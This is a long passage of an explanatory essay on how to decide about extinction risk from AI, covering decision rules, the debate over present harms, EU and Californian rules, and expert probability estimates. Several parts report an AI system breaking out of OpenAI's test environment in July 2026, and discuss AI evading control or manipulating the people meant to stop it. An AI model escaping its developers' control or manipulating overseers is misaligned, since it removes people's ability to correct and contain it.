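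The two rules disagree if the range is only 0.1% to 1%. At 1%, C averts 800,000 expected deaths, so it still wins under maxmin expected utility. But B's largest regret is now 300,000, while C's is still 420,000, so minimax regret favours B. An agency that minimises regret takes into account what it would lose by preparing for a danger that turns out to be small, a loss that doesn't count under maxmin expected utility.

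### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that the expected loss from some dangers may have no upper limit. This result, his "dismal theorem", depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning that they fall slowly as outcomes get worse. With little data, scientists are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and allowing for the chance that they have underestimated the spread raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. The other is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, as it does in standard formulas when θ is 1 or more.

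Jones's formula for a θ of 2, utility = 7 − 1/*c*, shows how the two combine. The probabilities here are invented.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Probability, thinner tail | Expected loss | Probability, fatter tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 0.1% | 0.099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.000999 | 0.01% | 0.0999 |

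With the thinner tail, each row adds much less than the one before, and the total never exceeds about 0.1. With the fatter tail, each further row adds about 0.1, so the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this means that people should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe depends heavily on judgements about extreme outcomes that data cannot settle.

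The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If the tail is thinner, or if the utility people can lose is limited, the expected loss is finite. He found unlimited losses implausible because they imply that people would pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of losing all their consumption. But people accept small risks of death for modest gains whenever they drive.

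For people now alive, the loss from extinction is limited. In Jones's formula, a person who dies loses only today's utility of 6, and living on less than a seventh of today's consumption is worse than being dead. The infinite total therefore comes from survivors in ever deeper poverty, not from extinction. If no loss can exceed 6, the expected loss with the fatter tail is only about 0.07. The theorem is more relevant to someone who believes AI could cause outcomes far worse than extinction, or who sets no limit on the value of future lives.

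### Dangers on both sides

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein agrees that it makes sense to spend money guarding against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance. But he warns that anyone who tried to take precautions against every risk would have to rule out every option, including inaction. Building advanced AI could cause extinction, but forgoing it could leave humanity without the means to stop an engineered pathogen. Since the worst case is extinction either way, maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, does not favor either choice.

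Some philosophers respond by limiting when the principle applies. John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could not accept the risky option's worst outcome. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner built a narrower precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be credible. The condition about gains may not hold for AI, since most people care a great deal about cures for disease. Someone with a high θ who expects AI to bring only wealth comes closer to meeting it than someone who hopes AI will let them live for centuries.

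A decision maker could also compare the danger of building AI with the dangers it could remove. Ord estimates the risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. If those estimates are right, building an AI that removed the whole pandemic risk would still leave humanity in more danger. If the risk from AI were only 0.1%, building it would make humanity safer. So anyone who argues for forgoing AI as a precaution still needs some idea of how likely the danger from AI is.

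### The most frightening story

Under maxmin expected utility, the highest probability in the range can determine the decision, which gives great influence to whoever supplies it. If one expert in a hundred puts the risk at 50%, and the agency accepts that figure as possible, it has to plan for 50%. An agency that treated every unquantified catastrophe this way might spend its whole budget on a few of them, leaving nothing for a harm like programme A's, which is 90% likely. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* likewise warns of serious problems with maximin, though it describes the rule as tempting when nobody can assign probabilities.

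Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible helps, but people disagree about which threats are credible. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers that motivated the California bill as "speculative fiction", while many AI researchers take them seriously. If a scenario must be either included or left out, a small change of opinion about its credibility can reverse the decision.

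Dominitz and Manski suggest a more gradual approach, which gives each scenario a weight between 0 and 1 according to how possible it is. Suppose the agency considers only two scenarios, a 0.1% risk with a weight of 1 and a 10% risk with a lower weight. Multiplying each regret by its scenario's weight leaves C's largest regret at 420,000 and reduces B's to 7.5 million times the lower weight. C remains the better choice as long as that weight is above about 0.06, so sceptics could discount the 10% scenario heavily without changing the result.

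Maximin does not work well with such weights. Dominitz and Manski propose that if an agency has chosen the option that would be best in some scenario, giving that scenario more weight should not make the agency switch. Minimax regret always meets this condition, but maximin sometimes violates it.

### McGinnis's case against regulation

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI to reduce existential risk would clearly do more harm than good. He considers the gains from AI certain and the existential risks neither imminent nor probable. He argues that regulators would hold back useful work because they could not tell which research was dangerous. He adds that national rules might give rogue states an advantage, and that compliance with international rules would be hard or impossible to verify. He would postpone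 regulation until more is known and meanwhile subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which he expects would also teach researchers about the dangers.

Druzin and colleagues reply that experts have not agreed that the risk is improbable, so governments cannot simply discount it. They add that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution, although Sunstein accepts precaution for potential catastrophes with unknown probabilities. Bengio responds to proposals to wait by arguing that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while nobody knows when AI will surpass human abilities. McGinnis also wrote before ChatGPT was released, and the danger is harder to call remote now that an AI system has broken out of a company's test environment.

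On verification, Bengio notes that very few companies supply the advanced chips needed to train the largest models. Governments might require chips that run only approved code, though he concedes this could fail if training became much cheaper.

McGinnis's doubt that regulators can identify dangerous research is harder to answer. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recommends regulating specific applications instead of AI in general. That would suit harms such as wrongful fraud accusations, but a system capable of escaping control could do so whatever it was being used for. McGinnis and Bengio do agree on investing more in AI that does not pose the danger.

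### Cheap safeguards and costly delays

Precaution is easiest to defend when a safeguard is cheap compared with the harm. At $10 million per life, programme C is worth $800 billion if the chance of extinction is 0.1% and $80 trillion if it is 10%. Across that whole range, C passes a cost-benefit test if it costs less than $800 billion and fails if it costs more than $80 trillion. An agency deciding on C alone needs a special rule for unknown probabilities only when the cost falls between those figures.

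Delaying AI could do much more harm. Suppose a year's delay led to 62 million deaths, as Bostrom's assumptions imply, and removed a tenth of the extinction risk. If that risk is 10%, the delay prevents 80 million expected deaths, a net gain of 18 million lives. If it is 0.1%, the delay prevents only 800,000, a net loss of about 61 million.

Under maxmin expected utility, society should delay, because it must plan for the 10% risk. Under minimax regret, it should go ahead, because its maximum regret is 18 million lives if it goes ahead and 61 million if it delays. The first rule favors a year's delay only if the delay removes at least about 8% of the extinction risk, and the second only if it removes at least about 15%.

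## Present harms first, or every AI risk at once

Under decision rules that focus on the worst case, a whole budget can go to extinction risk. Many researchers who study the people AI is harming now want the opposite priority, and they say that alarm about extinction already draws attention away from those people. Others call this a false choice, because the same safeguards can reduce both kinds of danger. The dispute is partly about ethics and partly about the factual question of whether concern about extinction takes money, laws and attention away from other harms.

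### Harms with known victims

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini calls people harmed by AI systems the "excoded". In a 2023 interview with The Markup, *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, she names Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, whom police falsely arrested because of AI. She warns that facial recognition is spreading, with plans to make face scans the default identity check at more than 400 American airports.

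In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an essay republished by AIPressRoom, Buolamwini argues that treating hypothetical dangers as more important shifts money and legislators' attention away from existing harms. She does not oppose guarding against deadly AI, and suggests that governments ban lethal autonomous weapons. She adds that companies claiming to fear their own products might end humanity could show they mean it by not releasing them.

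Buolamwini has also written that AI systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". That does not follow if danger is measured in expected deaths, since even a 1% chance of extinction far outweighs programme A's nearly certain harm.

Certainty about whether a remedy works matters more. According to a newsletter that AIPressRoom republished, Buolamwini's research on bias in facial recognition led companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft to change their systems and back away from selling the technology. Nobody can check in the same way whether a programme has made extinction less likely. If programme C reduced a 1% risk of extinction by less than about one part in 1,800, it would save fewer lives than programme A, and the agency might never find out.

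Present harms also fall unevenly. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) describes a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. It also cites a 2018 comparison which found that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, generates none. Developers who train AI on such data can easily overlook what people in poor countries need.

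Expected-value calculations leave out who suffers and who is responsible. The Dutch tax authority owed redress to the families it wrongly accused of fraud, even if the money could have averted more expected deaths elsewhere. Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction does not wrong the people it prevents from existing, so they have no comparable claim. This objection applies to the argument from 10¹⁶ future lives, but not to the argument from the eight billion people now alive, who include everyone AI already treats unfairly.

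Jecker and colleagues recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other concerns. But they think it is inconsistent to halt AI development while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume these dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential. Someone who accepts Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI well above the risk from engineered pandemics, would probably question that assumption.

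### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, explains how concern about extinction might crowd out attention to other harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Making extinction a global priority would therefore divert effort from biased decisions, job losses and mass surveillance, as well as from climate change and pandemics. Richards and colleagues would still fund some research on extinction.

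They also describe measures that might reduce one risk but make others worse. Restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, they might spend less time checking whether their results were reproducible or their models biased.

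Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising extinction may hinder work on known risks, but not the other way round. Yet if attention is limited, work on present harms also leaves less of it for extinction. To support their claim, they also have to assume that dealing with present harms would make extinction unlikely.

In its defense, they argue that a hostile AI would need fully automated mines, chip factories and power plants to survive without people, and control of powerful weapons to kill on a large scale. People could notice the danger and intervene at each of these points. An AI might instead manipulate people into helping it, but teaching people to resist today's scams and misinformation would make that harder.

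Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agree that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that later checkpoints would work, because a system far more capable than any human could probably obtain resources by itself and manipulate the people meant to stop it. Richards and colleagues also expected the checkpoints to show when to prioritise extinction risk. The AI system that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 passed none of the checkpoints they describe, which concern factories, weapons and data centres. Someone who waits for those signs could miss a danger that develops inside computer networks.

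### Whether society has to choose

Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, call the opposition between present harms and extinction a false dichotomy. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a similar case for regulation. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, borrow methods from corporate risk management. The combined argument for mitigating every risk at once has three premises:

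- No risk on the list is small enough to ignore.
- Many safeguards reduce several risks.
- Dealing with one risk does not require neglecting another.

Few writers on either side deny that every risk deserves some attention, but that leaves open how much each should get. Sætra and Danaher place AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact, with extinction as unlikely but extremely severe and bias as almost certain but less severe overall, though they intend these placements only as an illustration. *Big bang, low bar* supports taking even an improbable extinction seriously. Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but would not stop all research on it.

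The case for safeguards that address both present harms and future risks is that the two have some of the same causes. Brauner and Chan point out that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended. They give the example of a health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending to measure need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. A much more capable system that pursued the wrong measure could do much more damage. Competition is another shared cause, because it rewards companies that release AI before checking it properly.

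Independent audits are one proposed remedy. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and could also look for signs that a system can copy itself or evade control. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It can reveal whether a model produces abusive text, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Reducing present harms might also lower existential risk directly, since *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential dangers worse.

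Measures against present harms overlap only partly with measures against existential risk, as Brauner and Chan concede. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased or toxic text from training data might not reduce existential risk at all. An agency that has paid for audits that serve both purposes must still decide whether its next inspector should examine welfare systems for bias or test whether a new model can copy itself.

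The argument therefore depends most on the premise that dealing with one risk does not require neglecting another. Even if every risk matters and many safeguards overlap, a government with a fixed budget may have to leave some harms unaddressed. Researchers can use formal models to work out when it should concentrate on a few risks, but advocates of tackling all of them rely on the possibility that the budget is not fixed.

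Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that action on one kind of AI risk will hinder action on another. Politicians who accept one danger from AI may be readier to accept others. Fear of catastrophe could also win support for regulation from people who care little about privacy or discrimination, and lawmakers could later extend rules written for present harms to more advanced systems. If concern about extinction increases the total resources devoted to AI risks, work on present harms can get a smaller share and still receive more. For instance, if total spending doubled while the share for present harms fell from 80% to 60%, that work would receive 50% more money.

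Sætra and Danaher instead draw on standard risk management, in which an organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could therefore acknowledge the warning about extinction and decide to tolerate the risk for now. Every risk would get a response, though not always mitigation. They would match the effort to the level of risk and also consider how much further anyone could control it. They treat the scarcity of attention as a question for the two sides to settle by discussion.

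Some critics would not join that discussion. Sætra and Danaher report that the linguist Emily Bender does not regard people who worry about extinction as natural allies, and that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru links their outlook to eugenics. Such critics would think that agreeing on a risk matrix concedes too much. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim chance of cooperation on particular measures, such as audits and bans on military uses of AI.

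### Headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Depending on the experiment, they then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

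The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses produces some large results by chance.

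| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
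| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the February increase is statistically clear, and distraction would have produced a decrease. The fall in perceived impact in May is the only sign that extinction headlines might make present harms seem less important, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger June experiment did not reproduce that fall, and its results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

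Participants in these experiments could give every harm a high rating, whereas a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with money for one grant has to leave something out. The experiments also tested a single set of headlines, not years of news coverage. A September 2026 research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still describes the distraction question as contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but not as settling whether funding, expertise or regulators' attention is diverted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

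### Laws, grants and searches

Swoboda and colleagues look more directly at institutions. They break the distraction argument into claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They find these claims largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

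They also doubt that companies promote fear of their own products to avoid regulation, since tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of theirs. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral party. The paper concedes that concern about extinction could cause some distraction.

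Talk of extinction increased sharply in 2023, but the record from that year gives only limited support to the claim that it distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence about causes, because other news could have affected several kinds of search at once.

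Organisations working on present harms also kept receiving money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms.

Britain's AI Safety Summit, also in November 2023, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms. Swoboda and colleagues find that reasonable for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming instead of local air pollution. The House of Lords, however, warned that exaggerated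 fears of extinction must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophic risks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

None of these records can show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Interest in AI as a whole was growing fast in 2023, and without that talk, groups working on present harms might have received even more of the new money.

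### The list of risks in EU and Californian rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, four of which require particular attention. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these four as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the ability to carry out cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and democratic processes.

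The code does not rank these risks. A developer must write scenarios for each risk it identifies, analyse the danger and decide whether it is acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risks. A low risk of cyberattacks therefore does not make up for an unacceptable risk of losing control. But developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so two companies could put very different amounts of effort into the same danger.

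A developer must assess the four named risks in every case, but the same duties apply to discrimination only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk of its model. The chapter also covers only models, not the AI systems that other organisations build from them, so it would not apply to a tax authority's fraud detector.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 but signed a later one, *California SB 53* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced AI models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

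- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The threshold is far lower than the one in Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts. An accident that seriously injured 51 people and the extinction of humanity would both count as catastrophic, and the law does not rank one above the other. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing such risks. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks, but the law does not specify how they should divide their effort.

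Most present harms fall outside the California law's definition of catastrophic risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate conversations that damaged users' mental health would probably not qualify, however many people died.

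California deals with some of those harms in other laws. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects including companion chatbots, automated decisions, data privacy and deepfakes. The law on catastrophic risk did not stop legislators from passing bills on present harms, though they might have passed more or stronger ones if they had not spent time on it.

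## How likely extinction is and whether the estimates can guide policy

The European code and the California law do not specify how much effort should go to preventing extinction, which depends partly on how likely extinction is. Individual researchers' estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Some critics think governments should not use any of these figures.

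### The main estimates

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of those they reached, 2,778 researchers, or about 15%, replied. Some estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the probability of this outcome within the next 100 years, or as a result of humans being unable to control advanced AI.

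In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or other dangers, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records of predicting world events. They spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates of how likely an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years is. In the report's "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the "rapid" scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

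| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
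| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 10% |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. For the most general question in the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the average was 16.2%. Among the tournament's AI experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more.

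The wording also affects the answers. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who read the question about control gave a median twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

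Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience who had chosen to attend an event about the danger gave a median between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's general question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The agreement among the models adds little evidence, because they probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys.

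In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) also reported. His estimate is much more pessimistic than the researchers' median of 5%, which has no time limit and includes outcomes that people would survive.

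*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. People who work on AI safety know the systems well, but many chose the work because they already considered the danger serious.

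### Extinction and permanent loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any realistic way to regain influence over their future. Disempowered people might remain alive and even prosperous. They might lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another, without any disaster.

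Extinction is harder to cause than a lesser catastrophe because people live in scattered places and varied conditions. A disaster that destroyed most cities could still leave survivors. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why efforts to stop the disaster would fail and why nobody would survive or adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki note that evidence for one step toward extinction, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, does not establish the other steps.

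Because the 2023 survey combined extinction with disempowerment, its 5% median probably overstates the researchers' estimate of extinction alone. Forecasters in the tournament estimated extinction separately. The AI experts gave a median of 12% for a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters gave about 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate for extinction was about a quarter of their estimate for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about a fifth. If the ratio is also about a quarter for the 2026 panel, its figures imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress.

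A decision maker who counts only deaths should use the extinction estimates. Someone who considers permanent disempowerment about as bad as extinction can use the combined figure for both.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all these numbers as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability can provide that justification only if it comes from a sound method, and they find that none of the usual methods works for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

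Insurers estimate a driver's risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Researchers can use a tested theory to estimate the risk of an event that nobody has recorded. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory covers those.

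That leaves judgement, which people might trust from a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. They also show that people cannot tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

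The tournament's results partly support them. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The participants who had predicted these best did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the others.

The superforecasters underestimated progress in AI more than the specialists did. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%. AI won gold in July 2025. These errors weaken any low estimate of extinction that depends on slow progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep control. Epoch AI describes another group whose median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025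 were mostly right. Three-quarters of its members gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but their accurate forecasts of benchmarks do not show that they are right about that.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine possible biases in the other direction, because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. Bengio places that burden on those who see no danger, so the two sides would draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence.

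### Whether anyone can do without a number

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, objects that everyone makes claims about the future, including Narayanan and Kapoor when they call a risk "negligible". In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman argues that such words also imply a probability, but a vague one that readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves illustrate the confusion with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic.

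Choices also imply probabilities. If an agency accepts the other figures for programmes B and C and funds B to save the most lives, it is acting as if the chance of extinction were below 0.625%, even if it refuses to state a figure. *Big bang, low bar* compares the problem to NASA's decision to launch the Challenger space shuttle in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The engineers had too few trials to calculate the danger, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision maker has to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

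Hickman also values the way forecasts change with the news. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% ten weeks before it happened and at 70% two weeks before, while some newspapers still predicted that it would not happen. This example doesn't show that forecasts of extinction are accurate, because the question about Ukraine had an answer within months.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular estimates lack evidence. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do so if the risk is high. The reader also questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that is also a prediction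 about an unprecedented event.

### The chance that a low estimate is wrong

Some sceptics are confident that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low estimate deserves less trust than it seems to. An expert who calculates a probability has shown how likely the disaster is if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The overall probability also has to include the chance that it isn't:

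chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

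Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, some people feared that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. A safety analysis with about 30 steps put the risk below two in a billion per year. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that at least one step was wrong.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case, which relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. Only people on a surviving planet can make that observation, however dangerous the collisions are, so it could not by itself show that they were safe. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. By then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of a safety report whose reviewers had missed the flaw.

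Critics of the Large Hadron Collider feared that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood black holes is far larger than that.

Mangano and Steven Giddings had strengthened their case with arguments that would hold even if others failed. They argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If that were wrong, natural collisions should have produced similar black holes that would have become trapped in dense stars and destroyed them, yet astronomers can still see those stars. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more analysis before the collider started. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance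 of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming it was that low.

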